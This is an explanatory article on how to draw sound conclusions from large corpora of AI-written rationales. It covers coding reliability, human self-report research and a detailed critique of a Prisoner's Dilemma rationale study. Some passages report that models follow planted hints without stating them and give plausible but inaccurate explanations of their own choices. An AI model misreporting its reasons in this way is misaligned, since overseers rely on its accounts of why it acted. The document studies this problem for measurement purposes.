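# Drawing Valid Conclusions from Large Collections of AI-Written Rationales

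## What AI-written rationales are and what can be inferred from them

A rationale is any text in which a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, gives reasons for its own answer or action. Models now write rationales in very large numbers, partly because users ask for explanations and partly because models do better on hard problems when they write out their reasoning first. Researchers treat these texts as evidence. Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, drew conclusions about how models reason from about 32,000 rationales from Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments and about 780,000 words of reasoning from simulated nuclear crises. No team closely reads every text in a corpus, the whole collection a study is about, when it is that large. Researchers take samples, sort the texts into categories, often using another language model, and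 interpret the counts.

The counts may be wrong. Even correct counts may mislead, because a model that writes "I did this because of X" may have done it for some other reason, or for nothing one would ordinarily call a reason. Social scientists have a mature method for the first problem, called content analysis. The second problem is harder, and psychologists were already debating whether people's stated reasons are their real ones in the 1970s.

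### How a model produces a rationale

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses everything in its context (the instructions, the conversation so far, and whatever it has already written) to compute a probability for every possible next token, then picks one. That token is added to the context and the process repeats. The model generates explanations the same way as any other text. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) points out that when a model is asked why it gave an answer, its reply is a further output with the earlier answer as part of its input, and contains no printout of the network's internal activity. Models trained to reason at length before answering use the same process.

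So order matters a great deal, since a text can influence only what comes after it.

A *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought, is text that a model writes before its answer. The trace is in the context when the model produces the answer, so it can influence the answer, but the model might give the same answer whatever the trace contains.

Many experiments use a *reason requested together with the answer*, where the prompt asks for a choice and a sentence or two of justification in one reply. If the reason comes first, it works like a short trace, but if the choice comes first, it is already fixed before the model writes the reason (though some models produce a hidden trace before both). Readers of such a study should therefore check which order the prompt asks for before looking at the results.

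An *explanation requested afterwards* comes in a later turn, so it cannot have helped to produce the answer, but it may still be accurate. In the 603 sessions of *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models misjudged which text a teenager had written and, after learning the truth, explained the mistake once per session. DeepSeek V4 was the most self-critical, using a form of the word "stereotype" in 68 of its 114 explanations. Its behaviour did not improve correspondingly, and the paper concludes that such explanations are better read as plausible text than as a record of the process behind the judgment. That conclusion may well be right, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks, because a person can describe a bias accurately and still have it.

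The last kind of rationale is the *developer's summary of hidden reasoning*. Some companies withhold the raw trace and show users a shorter version, which a second model may have written. A summary can leave out steps and false starts, so a reason missing from it may still have been in the trace. A count of reasons in summaries therefore depends on both the model that did the reasoning and whatever summarised it.

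### Four claims of rising strength

Suppose a bank lets a model screen loan applications, and the model refuses one with the remark that the applicant's income is unstable. Call that reason X. A researcher with many such refusals might claim any of the following:

1. The text says X.
2. Texts of this kind say X more often than others.
3. Saying X predicts the action.
4. X caused the action.

Showing that the text says X requires the text and a rule for what counts as X. The rule must settle, for example, whether "he changes jobs a lot" counts as unstable income, and two readers who apply it separately should reach the same verdict. The count of "stereotype" above shows why this is difficult. As the paper warns, a word count cannot separate self-blame from other uses of the word.

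A claim about frequency needs a comparison between two defined groups of texts, each complete or randomly sampled and coded by the same rule, and an estimate of how large a difference chance alone would produce. The comparison should also account for length, because a model that writes 500 words mentions more of everything than one that writes 50. When a category is rare, a single coding decision can change the result. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, models blamed the text or the setup in only 4 of the 603 explanations. DeepSeek V4 wrote 3 of those 4, which gives an odds ratio of 13.2 against the other models and a p-value of 0.023. If a coder had judged one of those three differently, the p-value would have risen to about 0.09.

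Testing whether rationales predict a model's actions requires rationales paired with actions, including cases that were not used to find the pattern. A rationale written after a refusal will mention something bad about the applicant, because justifying a refusal requires it, even if the model actually decided by postcode. Prediction is informative when the rationale was written before the action and makes the forecast more accurate than one based on the application alone.

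Testing the causal claim requires an intervention. The researcher changes the income record, leaves the rest of the application alone, and runs the model many times because its outputs vary at random. If the model refuses less often, income stability affected its decisions. To test whether the *sentence* about income mattered, the researcher deletes or rewrites it in the trace and lets the model continue from there. Income stability and the sentence can each affect the decision without the other. To establish a motive, meaning a goal that caused the decision, the researcher has to vary the goal.

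The causes of a decision also may not appear in the rationale. Experimenters who plant hints in questions have found that models often follow the hint without mentioning it in the rationale. A corpus of rationales can therefore omit what caused the decisions it records.

### Content analysis, step by step

Content analysis is the systematic sorting of texts into categories to count them. The analyst first defines the *population*, the texts the conclusion is meant to cover. This could be everything a model writes or only its rationales in one game under one prompt. Excluding texts narrows the population. For *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recorded people talking while they solved arithmetic puzzles. Of 6,400 trials, they dropped 1,240 because the speaker had said nothing relevant, and some further exclusions left 4,947. Their findings therefore cover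 only trials in which people said something relevant.

*Sampling* comes next. A random sample is the safe choice for estimating how common something is, but other samples work better for getting to know the material. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) advises analysts, for example, to pick out suspiciously quick successes and to oversample rare but important cases. If mental health crises make up 5% of conversations but half of such a sample, their share of the sample is ten times too high, and the analyst has to weight it down before reporting a frequency.

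The *unit of analysis* is the piece of text that receives one code. Dubois and colleagues distinguish signals in single messages, in whole transcripts and in populations of transcripts. The choice of unit can greatly change a percentage. If ten rationales have ten sentences each, and one sentence in each rationale contains a threat, it is equally correct to report that threats appear in 10% of sentences or in 100% of rationales.

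The next step is to write the *codebook*, the rules for deciding which category a unit belongs to. A good one defines each category, gives examples and near misses, and includes an "other" category. First versions usually fail. In a worked example, Dubois and colleagues looked for refusals by searching agents' messages for the terms "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", then read messages and found that models also refused in quite different words.

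Coders need training. They practise on texts outside the final sample, discuss their disagreements, and revise the codebook. After that they work alone. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, write that a fair test of agreement requires independent coders, shared instructions, and a random sample of the units in question. They add that similar coders should be available elsewhere, which counts against using only the people who wrote the codebook.

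A language model can also do the coding much faster than people can. Two of the researchers in the arithmetic study took an average of 8 hours and 15 minutes to code 50 trials. At that pace, the whole set would take 816 hours. Claude 3.5 Sonnet coded it in under two hours for $74. But all seven models that Wurgaft and colleagues tried agreed with the human coders significantly less than the humans agreed with each other.

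*Reliability* is the degree to which different coders, or repeated runs of one LLM coder, give the same codes to the same texts. *Validity* is the degree to which the codes measure what the study says they measure. A rule that counts every "sorry" as remorse would be perfectly reliable but would have little validity as a measure of remorse.

### Kappa and alpha

The percentage of units on which coders agree is a poor measure of reliability when a category is rare. The computational linguist Artstein gives the example of a text of over 19,000 tokens in which about 200 belong to the category of interest. Two annotators who each marked 200 tokens, with no overlap, would still agree on 98% of the text.

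Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement one would expect from chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each coder uses each category. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. For the two annotators above, kappa is very slightly below zero.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

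alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Krippendorff's alpha is calculated using the disagreement expected from pooling all the coders' codes. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which two coders, Meg and Owen, judge ten items as 0 or 1 and agree on six. Their 20 codes are fourteen 0s and six 1s, so two codes drawn at random differ with probability 2 × 14 × 6 / (20 × 19) = 0.442. Observed disagreement is 0.4, so alpha is 1 − 0.4/0.442 = 0.095. Kappa is almost the same. Meg codes 20% of items as 1 and Owen codes 40% as 1, so chance agreement is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.56, and kappa is (0.6 − 0.56)/(1 − 0.56) = 0.091. Both values are close to zero because 60% agreement is only slightly more than would be expected by chance.

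Kappa and alpha differ when one coder consistently applies a category more often than the other. Suppose two coders disagree on 40 of 100 rationales. If the disagreements split evenly and each coder marks 50 rationales as fitting the category, kappa is 0.20. If all 40 disagreements go the same way, with one coder marking 30 and the other 70, kappa rises to 0.31. Alpha is about 0.20 in both cases. Hayes and Krippendorff object to kappa because systematic disagreement can inflate it. This flaw matters for LLM coders, which may well over-apply a category consistently.

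In practice, kappa suits two coders who sort every unit into unordered categories. Alpha also handles three or more coders, missing codes, and scales on which some disagreements are worse than others (a 1 against a 5 is worse than a 1 against a 2).

Analysts who measure reliability with alpha commonly require at least 0.800, and accept 0.667 for tentative conclusions. Those who use kappa often quote the labels that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, under which anything above 0.6 is "substantial", though Landis and Koch admitted that their cut-offs were arbitrary. It is better to choose a minimum based on how serious a mistaken conclusion would be, then test whether reliability reaches that minimum, not just whether agreement exceeds chance. In one example from Hayes and Krippendorff, five people rated the tone of 40 newspaper articles with an alpha of 0.76. The probability that the true value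 lay below 0.70 was about 1%, and the probability that it lay below 0.80 was about 95%, so the ratings would pass with a minimum of 0.70 but fail with a minimum of 0.80.

The test also needs enough examples of each code. *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, from the manual of the text-analysis program ATLAS.ti, gives a rule of thumb that there should be enough codings for chance alone to produce five agreements. If two coders each apply a code to 5% of texts, they will both apply it to the same text by chance once in 400 texts, so the rule requires about 2,000 texts.

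### People as a precedent

Even if the coding is sound and the model cites unstable income in most refusals, that may not be why it refuses. Psychologists have faced the same problem when people explain their own decisions.

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passersby to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but when asked why, nobody mentioned position. When the interviewers asked whether position had affected the choice, virtually everyone said no.

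Nisbett and Wilson argue that people asked for the cause of a response judge which causes would be plausible, rather than remembering what happened in their heads. The knit of a stocking, for example, is a plausible reason for liking it. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by having women read a job applicant's file in which the experimenters had varied five facts, such as her looks, her grades and whether she had spilled coffee. The women rated her on four qualities and reported how each fact had affected each rating. Other people, who saw no file, guessed how such facts would affect such ratings. The reports and the guesses correlated between 0.77 and 0.99. For ratings of intelligence, where everyone knows what ought to matter, the readers' reports correlated 0.94 with the true effects and the outsiders' guesses correlated 0.98. For how much the readers liked her, their reports correlated −0.31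 with the true effects. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

The studies have limits, several of which the two psychologists acknowledge. They picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, and some shoppers may have denied the position effect to avoid looking silly. An effect on a group also doesn't show why a particular person gave an answer. In another experiment, memorising word pairs such as "ocean-moon" raised the share of people who later gave a related answer, such as "Tide" for a detergent, from 10% to 20% on average. About half of those who gave such an answer after memorising the pairs would therefore have given it anyway, so a participant who explained that his mother used Tide may have been right.

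Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that the accuracy of verbal reports depends on when people are asked and what they are asked about. In their model, people can report what they are currently attending to, which is held in short-term memory. Someone who thinks aloud during a task reports this information. Someone who answers questions later has to retrieve the information or infer it, and will infer it when that is easier. In many of the studies Nisbett and Wilson reviewed, researchers questioned participants after the task, or about things that had never been in memory. For example, a participant cannot remember why she behaved differently from people in another experimental group, because she never made the comparison. Reports made during a task are far more accurate. In one card-sorting experiment that Ericsson and Simon cite, participants put the card where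 they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

Ericsson and Simon's defence of verbal reports has limits, though. Practised, automatic steps leave nothing in short-term memory to report, so a think-aloud record is better evidence that a reported step happened than that an unreported one didn't. They also list motives and reasons among the things that people may be unable to report directly, so even their more favourable theory gives reason for caution about answers to "why" questions.

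In 1940, the sociologist C. Wright Mills had set aside the inner causes of action and instead treated motives as vocabularies, the words people in a given setting use to explain their actions in ways others there will accept. The Encyclopedia of Religion and Society credits him with turning sociologists from the causes of action towards the language of justification. It also notes the drawback that his approach treats conduct as if it were unmotivated, and it records a strong dissent on this point. If we read a corpus of rationales as Mills read motives, the counts show which justifications are acceptable in a setting. This is a modest but useful finding, even if none of those justifications moved anyone to act.

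### Where the analogy with models holds and where it fails

Mills's idea applies well to AI-written rationales. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) put six moral dilemmas to 13 models and graded the answers on a six-stage scale of moral development. Stages five and six accounted for 86% of responses, regardless of model size, whereas stage four dominates among people. The smallest models are unlikely to reason about morality better than most adults do, so a simpler explanation is that the models learned the vocabulary of the later stages.

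In a modern counterpart to Nisbett and Wilson's outsider test, *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models' descriptions of themselves fitted other models about as well as they fitted the models that wrote them. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) likens model explanations to confabulation, in which patients with certain brain lesions give sincere, fluent and false accounts of their own behaviour, and it holds that models write such text without access to the mechanisms they describe. That is too strong as a general rule, because a model writing an explanation can draw on the internal activity it computed for earlier parts of the context, so some access is possible. Experiments are needed to tell whether a given explanation uses it. Research on people needed a similar correction. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that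 people may be able to report information that figured in their thinking without having access to the process that used it.

The comparison with thinking aloud is weaker. People's thinking would mostly proceed the same way without speech. Wurgaft and colleagues found that participants who talked solved 49% of puzzles, against 53% for those who did not, a difference short of statistical significance, and that the same puzzles were hard for both groups. A model's trace is part of its computation, because the model takes it as input at every later step. The trace is therefore more plausibly a cause of the answer than human speech is. That does not make it complete, since each token comes from a large computation that is not written down. Ericsson and Simon's assurance about thinking aloud rested on a theory of human short-term memory, so it cannot simply be applied to models. Developers also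 train models on which outputs earn approval, a pressure that volunteers in a think-aloud study hardly feel.

Models are much easier to experiment on than people. Nisbett and Wilson had to compare groups because a person can make a given choice for the first time only once. A researcher can give a model the same context a thousand times with one word changed. What caused a decision is hard to establish for a person but can often be established for a model, so researchers have less excuse for basing causal claims about models on the text alone.

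A large collection of rationales can also make conclusions seem more general than they are. Ten thousand rationales from one model are more like ten thousand interviews with one person than a survey of ten thousand people. They can establish that model's habits under those prompts very precisely without showing what another model would write.

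## 32,000 rationales from Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments

The Prisoner's Dilemma rationales mentioned earlier come from just five models. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, had these models play against each other and against simple programs, and asked for a reason with every move. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. Defecting always scores higher in a single round. When the same players meet repeatedly, though, a player can retaliate against a defection, so cooperating may earn more points overall if the match is likely to continue.

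In each of the seven tournaments, matches had a fixed 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after each round, so they lasted on average just under ten rounds, four rounds, or one and a third. Most tournaments began with 24 players: two copies each of a Google model, an OpenAI model and ten programs. The programs included Tit-for-Tat, which copies the opponent's last move, and Grim Trigger, which never cooperates again once the opponent has defected. Each tournament had five phases. All the players played one another in each phase, and successful strategies gained copies at the expense of unsuccessful ones before the next.

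Two tournaments used older models (GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash) and the others used newer ones (GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash), though all of these are now well behind the frontier. One "mutation" tournament repeatedly reintroduced a player that moves at random. The last tournament, the "LLM Showdown", added Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. Before each move, a model received the rules, the probability of the match ending and the moves so far, and had to write its reasoning followed by a single letter, C or D. The tournaments produced 31,949 moves, each preceded by a rationale.

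The moves alone show a large difference between the models, without any need to interpret text, though each tournament ran only once. In the 75% tournament, Gemini cooperated on 2.2% of its moves and OpenAI's model on 95.7%. OpenAI's model died out after two phases, while Gemini finished with 16 of the 24 places. Payne and Alloui-Cros also make claims about the reasoning behind the moves, and these claims depend on the rationales. They write that Gemini attends more to the time horizon (how long the match may last), that both models form views about their opponents, and that this reasoning is "instrumental" to their decisions.

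### Ten rationales out of 194

Payne and Alloui-Cros took a simple random sample of 10%, or about 3,195 rationales, which represents the whole corpus well. But their most interesting comparisons are between models within a tournament, and those groups differ greatly in size. The Showdown alone supplied 12,355 moves, 39% of the total. OpenAI's model made only 194 moves in the 75% tournament, so the sample should contain about 19 of them. The analysis kept only rationales that both coders had given the same horizon code, which left ten from this group. Three of those mentioned the horizon.

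A surprising conclusion rests partly on those three. OpenAI's model mentioned the horizon in 58% of its rationales when the chance of ending was 10%, in 43% when it was 25%, and in 30% when it was 75%. Payne and Alloui-Cros infer that its interest in the future declined as the future got shorter, which is the opposite of what one would expect. A confidence interval shows how little ten rationales can establish. Wilson's formula works well for small samples:

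(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of texts, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.3 and n = 10, the formula gives 0.356 ± 0.248, or about 11% to 60%, so the true rate could be as high as the 58% in the longest matches. The drop from 58% to 43%, based on 652 and 129 rationales, is probably too large to be chance, but a change in the mix of models could also explain it. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote only about a quarter of OpenAI's rationales at 10% but about half at 25%. If this older model mentions the horizon less often, its larger share alone would lower the rate.

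The contrast between the two companies' models still holds. In the 75% tournament, Gemini mentioned the horizon in 146 of 148 rationales, or 99%, with an interval from 95% to almost 100%.

Stratified sampling, which divides the corpus into groups (strata) and samples each one separately, would have made the small group usable. The natural strata here are the 15 combinations of model and tournament (two models in each of six tournaments and three in the Showdown). With the same budget of 3,195 rationales, an analyst could code all 194 from OpenAI's model in the 75% tournament and about 214 from each of the other groups. The small group would then have no sampling error, and a percentage in any other group would have a margin of error of at most about 7 points.

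A sample drawn this way no longer mirrors the corpus, so an overall rate needs weighting. OpenAI's 194 rationales, for example, would make up 6% of the sample but should count for 0.6%. The overall rate would also be somewhat less precise, because the Showdown's share would fall from 39% to 20%. Someone who wanted only the overall rate would do better with Neyman allocation, which makes each group's sample proportional to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of the code within it.

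No sampling design can make up for running each tournament only once. Rationales from the same match also share most of their history, so 200 of them contain less information than 200 from separate matches.

### One rule, two readings

Two language models coded the sample. They appear to be Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku, though Payne and Alloui-Cros misspell the version names. Both models had also played in the tournaments. The horizon code recorded whether a rationale referred explicitly, implicitly or not at all to the remaining rounds or the chance of the game ending. The opponent-modelling code recorded, as yes or no, whether the player articulates "a hypothesis about the opponent's type".

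The methods section reports a kappa of 0.79 without specifying which code it applies to. The appendix gives 0.75 for the horizon and 0.60 for opponent modelling, so 0.79 matches neither figure nor their average. The appendix is the better source because it includes the figures needed to recompute the kappa for opponent modelling. The coders agreed on that code for 86.6% of rationales, with Gemini coding 73.0% as yes and Claude 85.5%.

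chance agreement = 0.730 × 0.855 + 0.270 × 0.145 = 0.663

kappa = (0.866 − 0.663) / (1 − 0.663) = 0.60

The same percentages also show that in nearly all the disagreements, Claude coded yes and Gemini coded no. The coders disagreed on 13.4% of rationales, and Claude's yes rate was 12.5 points higher than Gemini's. The two kinds of disagreement must therefore add up to 13.4% and differ by 12.5 points, so only Claude coded yes on 12.95% of rationales and only Gemini did on 0.45%.

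| Per 100 rationales | Claude: yes | Claude: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini: yes | 72.55 | 0.45 | 73.0 |
| Gemini: no | 12.95 | 14.05 | 27.0 |
| Total | 85.5 | 14.5 | 100 |

In about 97% of the disagreements, Claude answered yes and Gemini answered no. Claude also answered yes for almost every rationale that Gemini did. Because their yes rates were so far apart, the coders could have agreed on at most 87.5% of rationales, for a kappa of 0.63, and they came close to that maximum.

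Payne and Alloui-Cros found out why by reading some of the 424 disputed cases. Gemini accepted a rationale only if it named a type of opponent ("they seem to be a TitForTat player"). Claude also accepted any rationale that reacted to the opponent's past moves, such as one that cooperates because the opponent has cooperated. They see this as a philosophical difference about what counts as theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others think. A simpler reading is that Gemini applied the written rule, which requires a hypothesis about the opponent's type, and Claude did not. A codebook that listed "reacts to the last move" as a near miss that doesn't qualify would probably have prevented most of the disagreements, and a trial round of coding would have shown the need for one.

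The two coders were fairly consistent but measured different things, so their kappa of 0.60 does not reflect the carelessness it would normally suggest. They need a clearer rule, and adding more coders would not help. One option is a graded code. *GENSTRAT* (2026), a study of strategic reasoning across many games, scores opponent modelling from 0 to 3: the rationale ignores the opponent (0), mentions it but treats it as fixed (1), predicts its likely action (2), or anticipates what the opponent will anticipate (3). Another option is to split the category. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), an LLM coder checks each reasoning trace for 17 separate justifications, such as the thought that one player's choice has no effect on the other's. Coders may still disagree about such categories, but readers can see which justifications they disagree about.

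Using players as coders adds another risk, because a model may recognise its own family's way of arguing more readily than another's. One could check this by comparing the coders' disagreement rates on Gemini's, Claude's and OpenAI's rationales, or by adding a coder from a company whose models did not play. A sample coded by people would be better still, because two models can make the same mistake. The description of the released data mentions a "hand-coded sample" of more than 5,000 rationales, but Payne and Alloui-Cros report no comparison between people and the LLM coders.

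They also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to sum up each player's character from the rationales. It likened Gemini to Henry Kissinger, OpenAI's model to Woodrow Wilson and Claude to George H. W. Bush. These comparisons are hard to treat as findings because there was no codebook and no second coder.

### What goes missing with the disputed codes

Payne and Alloui-Cros related the codes to the moves using only codes on which both coders agreed. Excluding the disagreements would do little harm if they were random slips, but nearly all of them involve rationales that react to past moves without naming a type of opponent. Dropping these leaves a comparison between rationales that name a type and rationales that do not respond to past moves at all.

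In the first round of a match there are no past moves to respond to. Judging by the termination probabilities, about 15% of all moves in the seven tournaments were opening moves, and both coders answered no for about 14% of rationales. The separate groups fit fairly well too:

| Tournament and model | Agreed codes | "No modelling" | Share | Expected share of opening moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, Gemini | 215 | 17 | 8% | 10% |
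| 10%, OpenAI | 243 | 27 | 11% | 10% |
| 25%, Gemini | 70 | 13 | 19% | 25% |
| 75%, Gemini | 147 | 103 | 70% | 75% |
| 75%, OpenAI | 11 | 10 | 91% | 75% |
| 10% with mutation, Gemini | 245 | 18 | 7% | 10% |
| 10% with mutation, OpenAI | 202 | 24 | 12% | 10% |
| Showdown, OpenAI (published as 25%) | 314 | 44 | 14% | 10% |

The last row is relabelled here because its published label is almost certainly a mistake. The row has 314 OpenAI rationales. The two 25% tournaments should have contributed only about 175 to the sample, while the Showdown should have contributed a little over 300 with agreed codes. OpenAI's model also cooperated in 96.5% of the cases in that row, close to its 95.7% in the Showdown and well above its 80% to 87% in the 25% tournaments.

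The published tables do not separate the rounds, so the link to opening moves is inferred from totals. If the inference is right, it undermines two findings. OpenAI's model cooperated in all 105 agreed cases where it did not model its opponent. Payne and Alloui-Cros suggest that cooperation is its default and that thinking about the adversary weakens it. But if most of those cases are opening moves, the figure mainly shows that the model starts by cooperating.

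Payne and Alloui-Cros also found that Gemini modelled its opponents much less in the 75% tournament. They count this as strategic thinking, since studying an opponent is of little use to a player who will hardly meet it again. But about three quarters of the moves in that tournament were opening moves, when Gemini had no behaviour to study.

### Does Gemini mention the horizon 95% or 70% of the time?

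Payne and Alloui-Cros describe time as a major preoccupation for Gemini. In their summary table, about 95% of its rationales mention the horizon (52.9% explicitly and 42.0% implicitly), against 76% for OpenAI's model. Their breakdown by termination probability adds up to lower rates, with 1,175 mentions in 1,678 rationales (70%) for Gemini and 558 in 970 (58%) for OpenAI's model.

The older models could explain only part of the gap. In the two tournaments that the breakdown lists separately for the newer Gemini (75% and mutation), 359 of 383 rationales (94%) mention the horizon, compared with 816 of 1,295 (63%) in the rows that mix older and newer models. The 95% may therefore cover the newer model alone, but the older Gemini wrote too few rationales to account for all the missing mentions. In the 10% row, 381 rationales don't mention the horizon, and the older Gemini wrote only about 210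 of that row's rationales. Even if none of those mentioned it, the newer Gemini must have left it out of about 170 of its roughly 870 rationales, so its rate in those tournaments is at most about 80%.

The two sets of figures probably also follow different counting rules. With 84% agreement, the sample should contain about 2,684 agreed horizon codes. Claude's rationales should account for more than 300 of these, leaving fewer than 2,400 for the other two companies' models, but the breakdown contains 2,648. It therefore seems to include rationales that received two different codes, perhaps "explicit" from one coder and "implicit" from the other. If the analysis counted some of those as not mentioning the horizon, the rates would be too low.

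The coders' overall rates provide another check on the summary table and the breakdown. Gemini found a mention of the horizon in 78.3% of all rationales and Claude in 75.7%. They can both have chosen "none" for at most 21.7% of rationales, and given their agreement rate they must both have done so for at least 15%. Mentions therefore make up between 74% and 82% of the codes they agreed on. The summary table implies about 87% and the breakdown about 65%, both outside that range.

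Payne and Alloui-Cros have released their code and data, so a recount should be possible. For now, it is reasonable to believe that Gemini mentions the horizon more often than OpenAI's model, but the size of the difference is uncertain because it is about 19 points in the summary table and about 12 in the breakdown.

### Reasoning or spandrel

Even if a recount confirmed every percentage, the rationales might have nothing to do with how the models chose their moves. Payne and Alloui-Cros ask whether the rationales are "integral" to the decisions, post hoc justifications of them, or "spandrels", a term from evolutionary biology for by-products that serve no purpose of their own. They argue that the rationales are integral.

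Payne and Alloui-Cros call the rationale "the pathway, not the echo" because the model writes it before the move. They add that the codes correlate with the moves. Both models cooperated less when they modelled their opponents, at least in the longer matches. After an opponent's defection, OpenAI's model retaliated 76% of the time when it modelled the opponent and never when it did not. The rationales also changed with events, as Gemini modelled its opponents less often after a defection. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the rationales would not be expected to vary so systematically if the models were merely generating justifications.

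Their last argument rests on moves that match mistakes in the rationales. The coded sample from the 75% tournament has only one rationale in which Gemini mentioned the horizon and still cooperated. In it, Gemini put the expected length of the match at four rounds, when the correct figure is one and a third. In another match, OpenAI's model wrote that both players had cooperated consistently, although its opponent had just defected, and then cooperated. They argue that the model would more likely have defected if it had decided from the real record and made up a rationale afterwards.

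The models wrote each rationale before the move, so it could have influenced the move, but as with any reasoning trace, this order doesn't show that it did. Gemini 2.5 Flash also produces a hidden reasoning trace before its visible reply by default. Payne and Alloui-Cros left most settings at their defaults, so the model may have chosen some moves before writing the published rationales.

The correlations are weaker evidence, because good post hoc justifications would also correlate with the moves. If an opponent has defected eight times in a row, defecting is sensible, and the obvious way to justify it is to mention the eight defections. The match history would then explain both the text and the move. In the mutation tournament, Gemini cooperated in 93% of the 213 rationales that mentioned the horizon and in 14% of the 22 that did not. Thinking about the future may have made Gemini cooperate,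 but the same pattern would appear if Gemini chose the move first and justified it afterward. A player stuck in mutual defection can justify its move from the opponent's record alone, whereas a player who passes up 5 points needs to appeal to the future.

Round number also affects both what a model writes and whether it cooperates. If a model always cooperates in the first round but never discusses its opponent until later rounds, it will seem to cooperate less when it discusses its opponent, even if nothing it writes affects its play.

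The change in Gemini's rationales after a defection is also smaller than Payne and Alloui-Cros suggest. They write that modelling dropped "precipitously", but the rate fell from 78.5% to 70.2%, and these figures pool tournaments with different horizons and opponents. The contrast in retaliation is striking for OpenAI's model, but only about 23 of its 149 moves after a defection came without modelling. A rationale for retaliation almost has to discuss what the opponent did, and a model that has overlooked the defection will neither discuss it nor retaliate.

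The same problem affects the argument from mistakes. If the model misreads the record while processing the prompt, that misreading can produce both the false sentence and the odd move, without the sentence influencing the move. The move also wasn't especially odd. In the 25% tournament with newer models, OpenAI's model cooperated after 18.5% of the rounds in which its opponent had exploited it. To interpret the two examples, we would also need to know how often such errors occur in rationales that end in ordinary moves.

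The existing data would allow a better test. All of a model's opening moves in a tournament followed the same prompt, because there was no history to include, so its replies differed almost entirely because of the random choice of tokens. In the 75% tournament, Gemini made roughly 1,000 opening moves and cooperated on about 30 of them. One could read those 30 rationales and a random sample of the rest, and count how many in each group overstate the length of the match. If the error is much more common before cooperation, match history and round number can't be the reason, so something in the generated text must have made the difference. The error itself might not be the cause, since an earlier phrase or the hidden trace could have led to both the error and the cooperation. Still, this would be much stronger evidence than two selected examples.

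### Changing the history and the text

Payne and Alloui-Cros did make one intervention, varying the probability that a match would end. When they raised it from 25% to 75%, with the same starting population, the newer Gemini's cooperation fell from 77% to 2%. This is good evidence that the horizon affected its moves. Testing whether its sentences about the horizon also affected them would require editing the rationale while keeping the match history fixed. The reverse experiment would keep the rationale fixed and change the history. It would also help to swap the letters C and D, since *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models often hold accurate internal beliefs about a game but convert them into good moves only weakly, partly because they favour particular action letters.

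Later studies have run parts of this programme on other models. In many of the objections above, the unnamed common cause is the match history, and Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested its effect directly in *The Memory Curse*. They had seven models play four repeated games for up to 500 rounds and varied how many past rounds the models could see. Cooperation fell as the visible history grew in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In one of the games, they then kept the history at 80 rounds but replaced 78 of them with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested this way. The content of the history therefore has a strong effect on moves, as the common-cause objection supposes.

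But the written reasoning had an effect too. With 80 rounds of history, Llama 3.3 70B always cooperated when it gave only its decision, but cooperated 6.9% of the time when it had to reason first. Liu and colleagues chose the game with the largest drop for each model, so this is an extreme case. The result is still hard to reconcile with the view that written reasoning is always a by-product.

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) found a similar effect in a one-round game, where match history cannot be a common cause. GPT-4o could keep its money or contribute it to a group fund. It contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly and in 33% when it first worked through 15 reasoning steps. The steps themselves may have pushed it toward keeping the money. GPT-4o had generated them from the game's instructions, and one list of steps ended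 with "ensure self-interest".

Both experiments show that having to write a rationale can change a decision, but not that the model's stated reason is what changed it. Liu and colleagues came closer to showing this by training Mistral 7B, a small model, on rationales about long-term benefits, all taken from one game. With 80 rounds of history, its cooperation rose by between 15 and 79 points across the four games, three of which it had not trained on. This could be evidence that reasoning about the horizon matters, but 98% of the training rationales ended in cooperation, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully exclude this. They also found models that mentioned past defections in up to about 90% of their traces and still cooperated at high rates. Models can evidently mention a factor without giving it much weight, which is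 a problem for any code that records only mentions.

Experiments can also separate two reasons that usually occur together. A model might cooperate with a copy of itself because it recognises itself, or because it expects the copy to make the same choice. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel found that a model cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices matched its own as with a copy. The expected match, rather than identity, therefore explained the cooperation. Testing Payne and Alloui-Cros's claims about horizon and opponent likewise requires varying each while holding the other fixed. *Do LLMs Possess Strategic Intelligence?*, a later tournament study, provides some of this variation because it tested 12 language models under different horizons, temperatures and memory conditions.

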